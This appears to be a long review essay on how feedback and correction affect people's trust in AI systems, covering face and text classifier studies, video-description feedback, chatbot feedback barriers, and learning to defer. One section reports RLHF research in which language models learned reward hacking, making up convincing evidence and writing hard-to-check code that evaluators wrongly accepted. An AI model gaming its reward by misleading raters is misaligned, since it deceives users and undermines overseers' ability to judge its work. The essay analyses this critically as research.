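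A falling line shows that the solver is improving on its own earlier attempts, but it is little evidence of how good the final route is. People in pilot tests had judged quality by the line's slope, so the researchers scaled the chart to make the slope similar for both solvers. This made the display especially uninformative, and a chart with a common scale might have misled people less. Still, the study shows that seeing how a system works can raise people's trust in it without giving them better grounds for that trust.

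The second study let 20 of its 30 participants test the solution themselves. It also added a medium solver, whose routes were 15% longer than the good solver's. Ten participants could only look at the routes. Ten could drag customers to a different place in the schedule and see the new distance, and the last ten could also press a button that found the best order of visits for one electrician.

People who could change the routes trusted the good solver significantly more than the medium one, while people who could only look at the routes did not. Five of the ten people who could only look trusted the medium solver more than the good one, but none of the ten who could change the routes did. Those who could change the routes also gave the good solver higher trust ratings, and the medium solver lower ones, than those who could only look.

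According to Liu and colleagues, this happened because trying to improve a solution is a way of checking it. Participants who changed routes by hand improved an average of 2.4 of the medium solver's six routes and none of the good solver's. This gave them a reason to trust the good solver and to distrust the medium one.

Each group had ten people, who had nothing at stake, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Liu and colleagues also doubt that the method would work as well for machine learning, where users often can't tell which of two outputs is better.

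### Different outcomes under the name of trust

Honeycutt and colleagues later proposed that their result conflicts with earlier ones because the tasks differed in how subjective they were, but some of the conflict may come from differences in what the researchers measured.

The forecasting experiments mostly measured willingness to use a model, and people can be willing to use something they don't trust. The option to adjust a forecast may have made trust less necessary, just as a driver who would never sleep in a self-driving car might use one that lets them take the wheel. The larger share of people who later gave up that option is some evidence against this reading, but Dietvorst and colleagues never asked participants directly how much they trusted the model. Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust but not use, so people who distrusted the face detector might still have preferred it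 to finding every face themselves.

People can enjoy having a say in a forecast without believing that the forecast is any better. In the third forecasting experiment, satisfaction clearly rose, but confidence did not rise significantly. A product team that measured only satisfaction would probably conclude that more control is always good, even though unlimited control made forecasts worse.

The route-planning and face-detection results may be consistent. People trusted a solver less when they found they could improve its routes, and everyone who corrected the face detector found on 18 occasions that they could improve its output. The comparison isn't exact, because people who made no corrections to the face detector had seen the same 18 errors, whereas people who could only look at the routes often didn't know anything was wrong with them. Even so, it means a fall in trust can be a correct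 response to what a person has learned.

Even with these distinctions, the email experiment conflicts with the face-detection study. It also used a questionnaire and had participants judge outputs that had a right answer, but feedback raised trust in the weak program. The two studies worded their questions differently, however. The email participants rated whether they would trust the program with a future job, after it had supposedly learned from them, while most of the face-detection statements were closer to questions about accuracy.

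## From images to text: the 2026 attempt to explain and transfer the finding

In July 2026, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan released a manuscript with three experiments that followed up their face-detection result. They wanted to know which part of the earlier set-up had lowered trust, and whether the same would happen with text. They concluded that people come to distrust a system when they correct its factual mistakes, but not when they give it their opinions. Their data don't establish this, because the new face experiment detected no loss of trust. The text experiments detected no effect of feedback either, but they differed from the face experiments in several ways.

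### Separating the repairs from the belief that the system learns

In the 2020 study, the same participants corrected boxes, believed that the detector was learning and waited for its updates. The new face experiment separated the corrections from the belief and the waiting. Every participant marked the detector's answers on 90 images as right or wrong, and some also had to correct the boxes. In both groups, the researchers told some participants that the detector would update between rounds and made them wait 45 seconds each time. They told the others that their answers would go to the research team for quality control. The detector was right 80% of the time in every round.

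This design has four groups, but the researchers recruited new people for only two of them:

| | Told that the detector learns | Told that researchers receive the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marked images only | New participants | Data from 2020 |
| Marked images and repaired boxes | Data from 2020 | New participants |

The analysis covered 107 people. Judging by the size of the 2020 groups, about half of them came from the earlier experiment, so this isn't an independent replication. If the 2020 sample happened to include unusually harsh correctors, their answers would bias the new result in the same direction as the 2020 result.

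The reuse did less damage than it might have, because each row and column of the table contains one old group and one new group. If online workers had become warier of AI between the two rounds of recruitment, both sides of each main comparison would have shifted by about the same amount. That would have distorted only the test of whether repairing boxes matters more to people who believe the detector is learning.

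### Results of the new face experiment

Telling people that the detector was learning had no detectable effect on any measure (for perceived accuracy, *F*(1,103) = 0.17, *p* = 0.676). The message may not have been very convincing, though. People who received it gave an average answer of 4.71 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, when asked whether the system correctly used their feedback. The study also did not separate the effect of the belief from that of the waiting, so a gain in trust from one could have cancelled a loss from the other.

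Repairing boxes also had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, though it narrowly missed the threshold (*F*(1,103) = 3.71). Honeycutt and colleagues report a *p* of 0.050, which is probably an error because this *F* corresponds to about 0.057, but the effect is not significant with either value.

Repairing boxes had a significant effect on only one measure, a question at the end of the session about how much the system had changed over the rounds. People who repaired boxes judged the change more negatively than people who only marked images (*F*(1,103) = 3.95, *p* < 0.05, eta squared = 0.037). This *F* value gives a *p* value of about 0.0495. Honeycutt and colleagues treat this as the experiment's main finding and say it supports their idea that repairing errors makes them more memorable.

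This is a fragile result to build on. The researchers tested two factors on three measures, for a total of six main comparisons. If neither factor had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one significant result. Participants also estimated the detector's accuracy after every round. People who had really seen a steeper decline should have lowered their estimates more from round to round, but the researchers found no significant sign of that. In 2020, with 153 people, repairing boxes had no significant effect on this same question.

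Honeycutt and colleagues report that neither repairing boxes nor believing in the updates had a significant effect on trust, the measure that gave the 2020 paper its title. They give no *F* or *p* values for these results.

In the abstract of the 2026 manuscript, the researchers nevertheless write that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer, whether or not the system improved. That sentence describes the 2020 experiment. None of the three new experiments varied the system's accuracy over time, and the only one that used faces didn't show a significant fall in either measure. Someone who reads only the abstract will probably think the researchers replicated their finding.

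### The chance of missing the 2020 effect

The importance of the non-significant result for trust depends on the experiment's power, or its chance of detecting a real effect. The size of the 2020 effect gives a rough estimate of that power.

In 2020, the gap in trust was about 0.45 standard deviations. Suppose that this is the true effect of repairing boxes, and that the 107 people split into groups of 53 and 54. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which the observed gap would differ from the true one by chance, is then

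√(1/53 + 1/54) ≈ 0.193 standard deviations.

The expected gap is 0.45/0.193, or about 2.33 standard errors. With this many people, the observed gap must be at least 1.98 standard errors to be significant. The expected gap is only 0.35 standard errors above that threshold, so the experiment had about a 64% chance of detecting the 2020 effect.

This estimate is probably too high. Statistically significant results tend to overstate effect sizes, because overestimates are more likely to reach significance. The 2020 gap may also have come partly from the belief or the waiting, both of which this comparison removes. If repairing boxes alone lowers trust by 0.3 standard deviations, the experiment's power was only about one in three. The calculation also treats all 107 people as new, although about half had already contributed to the 2020 result.

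The trust result is hard to use because its figures are missing. The gap wasn't significant, so it must have been smaller than 0.38 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.38 to either side of the observed gap, so it would still include the 2020 value of 0.45 unless that gap was below about 0.07 or in the opposite direction.

The two face experiments' results for perceived accuracy are closer than their verdicts suggest. The 2020 gap was about 0.43 standard deviations. The 2026 gap was about 0.37, assuming the people who repaired boxes again gave the lower estimates, as the researchers' conclusions imply. Some of this agreement comes from the shared data, but the new experiment gives little reason to think the 2020 effect on perceived accuracy has gone away.

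### Textbook passages and the system's five reasons

For the text experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues built a Naive Bayes classifier to decide whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. This simple type of program learns how often each word appears in each subject and combines the evidence from all the words in a passage. Unlike the face detector, it was a working system, although it didn't learn during the session.

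The researchers gave the classifier flaws that a person could notice. They trained it on only the first 70% of each book, which left out words that appear only in later chapters. This mattered most for history, because that book ran in chronological order. They also made "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", which had been strong evidence for computer science, count as evidence for history instead.

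Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages. The classifier correctly labelled 12 of the 15 passages in each round, again 80%. Beside each label, it listed the five words that had contributed most to the decision and highlighted them in the passage. Participants rated how relevant these words were.

One group gave no feedback, and the researchers told its members that their answers would go to people for quality control. Another group corrected the subject label and rated the words, supposedly to improve the classifier. A third group did the same, but could also replace the five words with better ones and rank them by importance. Both feedback groups waited 45 seconds between rounds for a supposed update.

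The researchers ran the experiment first with 144 crowd workers from Mechanical Turk and then with 94 computer science students at the University of Florida. All the crowd workers read the passages in the same order. For the students, the researchers varied the order of the three sets of passages so that each order was equally common.

Feedback had no significant effect in either experiment. The table sets these results beside those for faces:

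| Effect of feedback on | Faces, 2020 (153 people) | Faces, 2026 (107 people) | Text, crowd workers (144 people) | Text, students (94 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | Lower (*F* = 6.99, *p* < 0.01) | Not significant (*F* = 3.71) | Not significant (*F* = 0.951, *p* = 0.389) | Not significant (*F* = 0.871, *p* = 0.422) |
| Trust | Lower (*F* = 7.61, *p* < 0.01) | Not significant (no figures) | Not significant (*F* = 0.846, *p* = 0.431) | Not significant (*F* = 1.509, *p* = 0.226) |
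| Judgement of how the system changed | Not significant | More negative (*F* = 3.95, *p* < 0.05) | No result given | No result given |

Feedback also didn't significantly change how relevant people found the five words (*p* = 0.619 for the crowd workers and 0.430 for the students). The figures for the student experiment's trust test imply 104 participants, which looks like a mistake because the researchers had excluded ten of those people for judging the labels poorly. This is unlikely to have changed the test's conclusion.

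The text experiments could also have missed a real effect. If editing the words lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations and correcting labels did nothing, then with equal groups the crowd-worker experiment would have had about a 60% chance of detecting a difference, and the student experiment a little over 40%. Both experiments would miss it nearly a quarter of the time.

The comparison between images and text is weaker still, because Honeycutt and colleagues never tested it directly. They found an effect in one task but not the other, then tried to explain the difference. The blog post *The difference* (2005) calls this a common mistake in applied research, since a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other.

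A later post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives a similar example, in which two identical experiments yield *p* = 0.005 and *p* = 0.2. Their results lie 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, so they are 1.53 apart. But the difference between two results is noisier than either result, so the gap amounts to only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, which could easily be due to chance. The 2020 trust effect had a *p* of about 0.007, and the student experiment had 0.226. The designs differ too much for the same calculation, but here too, one low and one high *p*-value don't establish that the effects differ. The effect twice failed to appear in text, but it may be no weaker there than in images.

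### Accuracy that seemed to fall for faces and rise for text

The clearest results in the 2026 manuscript are changes in people's accuracy estimates across rounds, which were unrelated to feedback. Every system was right exactly 80% of the time in every round, but estimates for faces were lower in the third round than in the first (*F*(2,206) = 11.88, *p* < 0.001, eta squared = 0.022). For text, the crowd workers thought the classifier had improved in each round (*F*(2,274) = 99.328, *p* < 0.001, eta squared = 0.166), and the students gave higher estimates in the third round than in the first (*F*(2,182) = 14.194, *p* < 0.001, eta squared = 0.045). The students also thought the classifier's five words had become more relevant.

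Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people who looked at the classifier's reasons gradually came to accept its reasoning, whereas obvious mistakes with faces lowered people's confidence. They partly attribute the rise in estimates to giving feedback, which had people compare their own reasoning with the system's. But the estimates also rose among people who gave no feedback, with no significant difference in the size of the rise between the groups, so giving feedback can't be the main reason. Looking at the five words, which everyone did, might explain the rise.

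The order of the passages may account for much of the rise among the crowd workers. They all read the same passages last, and those may have contained less obvious mistakes. When the researchers varied the order for the students, round accounted for 4.5% of the variation in estimates instead of 16.6%. The students also worked for course credit and took 24 minutes on average instead of 19, so the change of order may not be the only reason for the difference. Estimates still rose somewhat when the order varied, and the passages alone can't explain that part of the rise. Honeycutt and colleagues report no similar check for the faces, where the decline could also have come from the particular images in the last round.

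They describe these drifts as participants distrusting or mistrusting the system "over time". Participants answered the trust questions only once, at the end of the session, so the drifts were in perceived accuracy.

### Facts, opinions and the earlier studies

The subjectivity hypothesis is meant to explain both these experiments and the conflicting results of earlier ones. It proposes that when an output has one right answer, people who correct it are fixing the system's mistakes and will think worse of the system. When the answer is open to opinion, they are teaching the system their own preferences and may like it better for that. This seems plausible, since most people would probably rather adjust their film recommendations than delete boxes from photographs.

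In the text task, each passage came from one of two books, so its label had a right answer, and only the choice of the five most relevant words was subjective. If correcting factual errors causes distrust, people who corrected labels should have trusted the classifier less than people who gave no feedback, but the researchers detected no such difference.

This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. With only two possible subjects, anyone who says that a label is wrong has already given the right one, so correcting labels took almost no extra work. All the participants judged the labels and rated the words. The label-correcting group differed mainly in believing that the classifier was learning and in having to wait between rounds, and these had no detectable effect with faces either.

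The earlier studies don't divide neatly into studies of facts and studies of opinions. Honeycutt and colleagues cite three in which control had good effects, and describe the feedback in them as even more subjective than choosing the five words. One let people adjust a system that recommended academic papers, and they then found the same recommendations more relevant, which is a matter of preference. In another, by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants forecast test results. These forecasts had right answers, although participants could not be sure at the time whether a forecast was wrong.

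The email experiments of Smith-Renner and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because participants who corrected labels that had a right answer trusted the weak program more. The 2026 manuscript doesn't discuss these experiments.

Honeycutt and colleagues cite the dog-breed experiment of Iuzzolino and colleagues as evidence that correcting objective errors can cause distrust. But everyone in that experiment gave feedback, so it can't show how giving feedback affects trust. The main evidence for the objective half of the hypothesis is therefore the 2020 face experiment, with partial and overlapping support from the new experiment.

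Subjectivity may also affect trust before anyone gives feedback. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports that people relied on algorithms less for subjective tasks than for objective ones. In one experiment, advertisements for dating advice drew clicks from 2.1% of people when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports no general preference for human answers when people evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, so the effect may depend on what people are asked to do. Neither study tested feedback, and user control can still increase trust in tasks where it starts low.

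### Explanations and effort

Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity by itself, and that the text task also included more explanation than the image task. A box around a face shows what the detector found, but not why. In the text task, participants in all three groups saw the five words that showed why the classifier had chosen a subject.

Explanations can change people's opinion of a system even when those people give it no feedback. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Nourani and Ragan worked on both that study and the face experiments.

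*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that adding an explanation lowered trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time and made no difference to trust in one that was right 3% of the time. The researchers also recorded whether people accepted the predictions. When the classifier was 76% accurate, close to the 80% in the face and text experiments, people relied on it most if its explanations reflected how it worked, and rejected its predictions most if its explanations were random. The effect of highlighting five words is therefore hard to predict, but it could easily be as large as the feedback effect that Honeycutt and colleagues were looking for.

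In their 2020 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues suggested that explanations might offset the distrust caused by feedback. Before the text experiments, they again expected explanations to help, and predicted that people who edited the five words would feel they were explaining their reasoning to the system, not just telling it that it was wrong. The absence of an effect in text fits this prediction as well as the one about subjectivity.

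The tasks also differed in when people did extra work. In the face experiments, they did it only when the detector had made a mistake. In the text experiments, they could edit the five words for any passage, including the 36 that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the extra work no longer singled out the errors. If memorable errors caused the loss of trust in 2020, spreading the work across correct and incorrect labels could have removed that loss, even if every word had been a matter of fact.

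Honeycutt and colleagues advise developers to use feedback mainly to give people more influence over a system, and less to collect objective corrections. That may be good advice for a recommendation system. But developers of a fraud filter or a medical scanner need to know which of its answers were wrong, and the evidence that collecting such corrections harms trust is too weak to justify giving them up.

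### An experiment that would isolate the cause

Testing the explanations against each other requires varying subjectivity, effort and explanation separately within one task, which could use the textbook passages. Every participant would see the same passages with the same nine errors, be told the same thing about whether the classifier was learning, and wait equally long between rounds.

To vary subjectivity, the researchers could change only what they tell people about the task. Half would hear that experts had agreed on the correct words for identifying each passage, and the other half that the choice was a matter of opinion. Castelo and colleagues did something similar with forecasts of a stock index, describing the task to some people as a matter of numerical indicators and to others as a matter of feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 under the objective description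 and 0.22 under the subjective one. The gap nearly disappeared when people had first read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions. The new experiment should ask participants how subjective they found the task, to check that the description worked.

Effort would have three levels: giving no feedback, clicking on one word in each misclassified passage, and marking and ranking five words. People can give feedback with or without the classifier's own five words on the screen, so the researchers could show those words to half of each group and hide them from the rest. *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, a dissertation on interactive machine learning, likewise treats a system's explanations and users' guidance of the system as separate matters.

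The competing explanations predict different results in these 12 groups. If subjectivity explains the loss of trust, marking words should lower trust only among people who believe there is a correct list. If effort explains it, the loss should be greater for five words than for one, whatever people are told about the task. If explanations protect trust, the loss should appear mainly in groups that can't see the classifier's words.

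Such an experiment would need many more participants than any of those in the 2026 manuscript. About 155 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.45 standard deviations between two equal groups. Showing that the gap exists under one description of the task but not the other takes about four times as many, or 620, because chance affects both gaps. The one-click groups would bring the total to about 930. Recruiting that many people online is feasible, since Iuzzolino and colleagues recruited 630 for 50 cents each, though for a session less than half as long. The researchers should also decide in advance whether trust or perceived accuracy is the main outcome, and Antoniou's preregistered experiment is a precedent.

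Another group would help test the memory explanation. Its members would mark five words in nine passages that the classifier had labelled correctly, and would flag the misclassified ones without marking any words in them. They would do as much work as the people who marked words in the misclassified passages, but the marking would not draw their attention to the errors.

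## Models retrained on human judgement: real and apparent accuracy

None of the systems in the trust experiments learned from their users during use. When developers do train a model on human judgements, the result depends heavily on what those judgements contain. Corrections identify what the model got wrong, but approval shows only that somebody was satisfied, and a model can learn to satisfy people without becoming more accurate.

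### Four ways to correct a video description

In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) collected feedback in four forms and trained models on each. Participants watched short video clips, each with a one-sentence description such as "Person carries bags of books up the stairs". Half of the descriptions were accurate, and the rest contained at least one error. The analysis covered 136 people, who had 30 minutes to review up to 100 clips.

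Each participant used the same form of feedback throughout. Some answered yes or no to whether the description was accurate, some marked the wrong words, and others replaced the wrong words with the right ones. The rest wrote free text, which let them rewrite the whole sentence and add details.

Yes/no answers were the fastest, and marking words took 1.49 standard deviations longer. Replacing words and writing free text took longest, with no significant difference between them over the whole session. Free text took 4.79 standard deviations longer than yes/no answers.

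Shahriari and colleagues split each description into parts, such as the person, the action, the object and the place, and measured quality as the share of parts that the participant handled correctly. A yes/no answer scored 1 or 0. Free text scored significantly higher than every other form, by 0.59 to 0.83 standard deviations, but it had an advantage in the scoring because people who typed could earn more than 1 by adding accurate details. The researchers acknowledge this, and put more weight on how the scores changed during the session.

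Free text led until the last quarter of the session, when its quality fell below that of marking or replacing words. The drop from the first quarter to the last was about two standard deviations. By then, people were also writing free text faster than others were replacing words. The researchers attribute the decline to fatigue and boredom, but they inferred this from the falling scores and didn't ask participants how tired they were. Some people may have been hurrying instead, since 100 clips in 30 minutes leaves 18 seconds for each. The researchers suggest using free text early and more structured corrections for long sessions.

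### Accuracy after training on each kind of feedback

The researchers then trained two vision-language models, which take in both video and text, on 80 of the clips with people's feedback. They tested whether the models could tell if descriptions of ten other clips were accurate:

| Feedback used in training | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
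| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

The most detailed feedback produced the most accurate models, but yes/no answers gave most of the improvement for much less work. Marking which words were wrong seems less worthwhile than answering yes or no, since it took longer and did no better with one model and worse with the other. The researchers suggest that people may disagree about which words are wrong, which would make this feedback less consistent.

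They also tried using a language model to turn the simpler feedback into full sentences. With replaced words, this raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%, higher than with free text. But accuracy fell from 65% to 26% when the feedback was a yes/no answer. A "no" doesn't explain what is wrong with a description, so the language model had to make something up.

These percentages are a weak basis for choosing a feedback method because there were only ten test clips. The unrounded figure for replaced words was 83.6%, which can't come from ten right-or-wrong answers, so the researchers presumably tested several people's feedback on each clip. Answers for the same clip aren't independent, and one unusual clip could change the ranking.

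A more serious problem is that the prompt, as the researchers describe it, contained the person's feedback as well as the description. A model given the user's answer of "no" can repeat it without using the video. The results may therefore show how well a model uses a reviewer's comment, whereas a developer would usually want to know how well it checks descriptions without a reviewer. The 40% baseline also makes every kind of feedback look more effective than it is, because guessing at random would score about 50%.

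None of the participants used the retrained models, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed the improvement or trusted the models more.

### Why users give little useful feedback

Shahriari and colleagues gave their participants course credit to comment on every clip, whereas chatbot users can and usually do ignore the chatbot's mistakes. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback. Much of that feedback was as vague as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

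To find out why, they interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex tasks. They describe four barriers, each involving both the chatbot and its user:

- **Common ground:** the chatbot loses track of the task, and the user gives up or starts a new chat instead of steering it back.
- **Verifiability:** the chatbot makes things up, and checking is so much work that the user skips it.
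- **Communication:** the chatbot doesn't ask what a vague request means, and the user can't put the problem into words.
- **Informativeness:** the chatbot does too much or too little, and the user replies with something like "try again".

There are four barriers because the researchers coded the interviews with the philosopher Paul Grice's four rules of cooperative conversation and derived one barrier from each. The interviews show that these problems occur, but they can't show how common each one is or whether the list is complete.

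Sharma and colleagues then built a chat interface meant to make feedback easier. Users could attach comments to particular passages, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel of clarifying questions generated by the model. Twenty people each did one writing task with this interface and another with ordinary ChatGPT. With the new interface, users said specifically what to change in 91% of their feedback messages, compared with 66% in ChatGPT, and referred to the goal of the task in 58%, compared with 32%. Their messages averaged 585 characters, compared with 242. The share of clearly worded messages didn't differ significantly.

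Although the feedback was better, participants rated the resulting writing about the same, at 3.91 out of 5 with the new interface and 3.87 with ChatGPT. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. Some of the gain in specificity was nearly automatic, since a comment attached to a sentence already shows where the problem is. The researchers didn't train a model on any of this feedback, so its value for training is unknown.

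The verifiability barrier matters especially for training. One participant described checking a chatbot's output as "more of a gut check" than a line-by-line reading. If many users check this way, their approval mostly reflects how an answer looks.

### How ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a model on such approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe it as the most popular method for refining a language model after its initial training. It typically works as follows:

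1. People judge a set of the model's outputs. Often they see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They adjust it until the answers that people preferred tend to score higher.
3. The language model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
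4. An algorithm, commonly one called proximal policy optimisation, slightly changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat many times without any person judging the answers.

In the usual version of step 2, the reward model's scores for two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), are converted into a predicted probability that a person would prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

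Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Developers train the reward model to give scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. They usually also penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for text unlike anything people judged.

The reward model is necessary because having people rate every new answer would be too slow and expensive. But training then raises a score that is only a proxy for human approval, which is itself only a proxy for correctness. If raters overlook a certain kind of error, nothing trains the reward model to penalise it. If confident arguments impress them, the language model can get a higher score by arguing confidently for a wrong answer. Raising the score without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking.

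### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF could teach a model to mislead people when nobody had asked it to. They used language models that were small by 2024 standards and two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, the model was given a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to decide which answer was right. They had the passage but only three minutes to decide. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 15 minutes' reading at an ordinary pace.

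In the programming task, the model wrote a short program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, the evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained two reward models for the reading task, one on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated human checking, because students in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

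| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. That increase means over-reliance rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

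Approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model is right half the time, and that evaluators accept 70% of its right answers and 47% of its wrong ones. They approve 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 47 = 58.5% of its answers. If training makes the wrong answers as convincing as the right ones, approval rises to 70% while accuracy stays at 50%. Approval is then no evidence that an answer is right, because evaluators accept right and wrong answers equally often. The real evaluators came close to this in the reading task with the general reward, where their error rate was 48.2%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. With the task-specific reward, their error rate was above 50%.

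The programmers evaluating the model's code put in no less effort after RLHF, spending slightly longer on each program (558 seconds on average, against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the programs written after RLHF were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the official tests. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, but failed the evaluator's first test. In the reading task, the model after RLHF argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence.

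### Missing text in the reading experiment

The reading result is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the original code cut each passage to about 480 tokens during training, roughly a tenth of the average length. As a result, the model had usually not seen enough of the passage to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, a later and larger model, check the shortened passages, it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set did not contain enough information.

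The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they had little basis for scoring an argument except how plausible it sounded. A model that can't find the right answer, and whose reward doesn't depend on finding it, has little to learn except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward, the score rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. But the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

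They then gave the full passages to both the language model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, RLHF raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%.

This doesn't show that the missing text caused the original reward hacking. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the revised prompts must therefore have been enough to stop the reward hacking, by the researchers' definition. The claim in their summary that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking goes further than this comparison supports. The full passages do seem to account for most of the gain in accuracy.

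They also didn't repeat the human evaluation. A model that gets 72% of questions right could still give wrong answers to the other 28% that are more convincing than the ones it gave before training. Higher accuracy makes people less likely to encounter a misleading answer, but it doesn't show that they would catch one.

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said they had deliberately withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also argued that shortened inputs are common in RLHF software, although the largest laboratories may be able to avoid them. The argument about hurried raters is a reasonable one for the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the text. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a story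 would presumably let it read the story. The 2024 paper described its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction.

The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the experiment. The original experiment had only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

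In their critique, Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that participants in the 2024 study accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. But their critique means that the size of the effect in the reading task is a poor guide to what happens when a model has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

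### Underrating and overrating a system

Correcting a system and training it on approval can distort people's judgement of its accuracy in opposite directions. In 2020, people who corrected a face detector thought it was less accurate than did people who only marked its output as right or wrong. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more of a language model's answers after RLHF, though the model was hardly more accurate. Someone relying on users' opinions would have wrongly concluded that correcting the detector had made it worse and that RLHF had made the language model better.

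The two cases aren't exactly parallel, because Wen and colleagues had evaluators judge one answer at a time and didn't ask them how accurate the model was overall or whether they trusted it. A person who approves many answers will probably come to think well of the system that wrote them, but the study didn't test this.

The remedies probably differ too. If people underrate a system because they remember the errors they repaired, showing them its actual record might correct the impression. That won't help if people overrate a system because they can't recognise its errors, since a record compiled from their approvals would count those errors as correct answers.

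Developers therefore need a measure of correctness that doesn't come from the people whose approval they are training on. Wen and colleagues used the official tests for the programming task and, for the reading task, answers that several people had worked out without a time limit. Checking every answer this way would be too expensive, but a developer could check a random sample before and after each round of training and compare the results with the quick ratings. If approval rises by ten points but correctness in the sample doesn't change, the ratings are no longer a good guide to whether the model is improving.

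## Wildlife photographs: what people do when the AI defers to them

A model that isn't accurate enough to decide every case can still be useful if it hands the doubtful ones to a person. Whether this deferral helps depends on how accurately people decide those cases, and researchers have usually estimated that accuracy from answers people gave when no AI was involved. Experiments with live participants suggest that such estimates can be wrong by several percentage points. People's accuracy changes with what they are shown about the AI and with the mix of cases they receive.

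### When a system should defer

The name "learning to defer" comes from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). An older method, rejection learning, let a model decline a case for a fixed penalty, regardless of who would decide it next. *Predict Responsibly* replaced that penalty with the loss the next decision-maker would incur on the case. In the paper's example, a program is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would have it pass these to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should decide anyway.

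Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe such a system as two functions. The classifier *h* looks at a case *x* and gives an answer *h*(*x*). The rejector *r* gives 0 if that answer stands and 1 if the case goes to a person, whose answer is *m*. If *y* is the right answer and all mistakes are equally costly, the loss of the whole system is its error rate:

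*L*(*h*, *r*) = P(*r*(*x*) = 0 and *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) + P(*r*(*x*) = 1 and *m* ≠ *y*)

The first term covers the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second covers the person's mistakes on the rest. Neither term includes mistakes the classifier would have made on the deferred cases.

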